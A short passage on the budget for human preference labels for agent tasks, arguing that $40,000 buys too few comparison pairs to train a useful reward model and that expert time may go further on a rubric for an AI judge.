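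The plan depends on cheap pairs. For the agent tasks that cost $20 to prepare and $5 to judge, two labels per pair would be best, and $40,000 would buy only 1,333 pairs. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. For such tasks, the experts' time is probably better spent writing a rubric and checking how an AI judge applies it.
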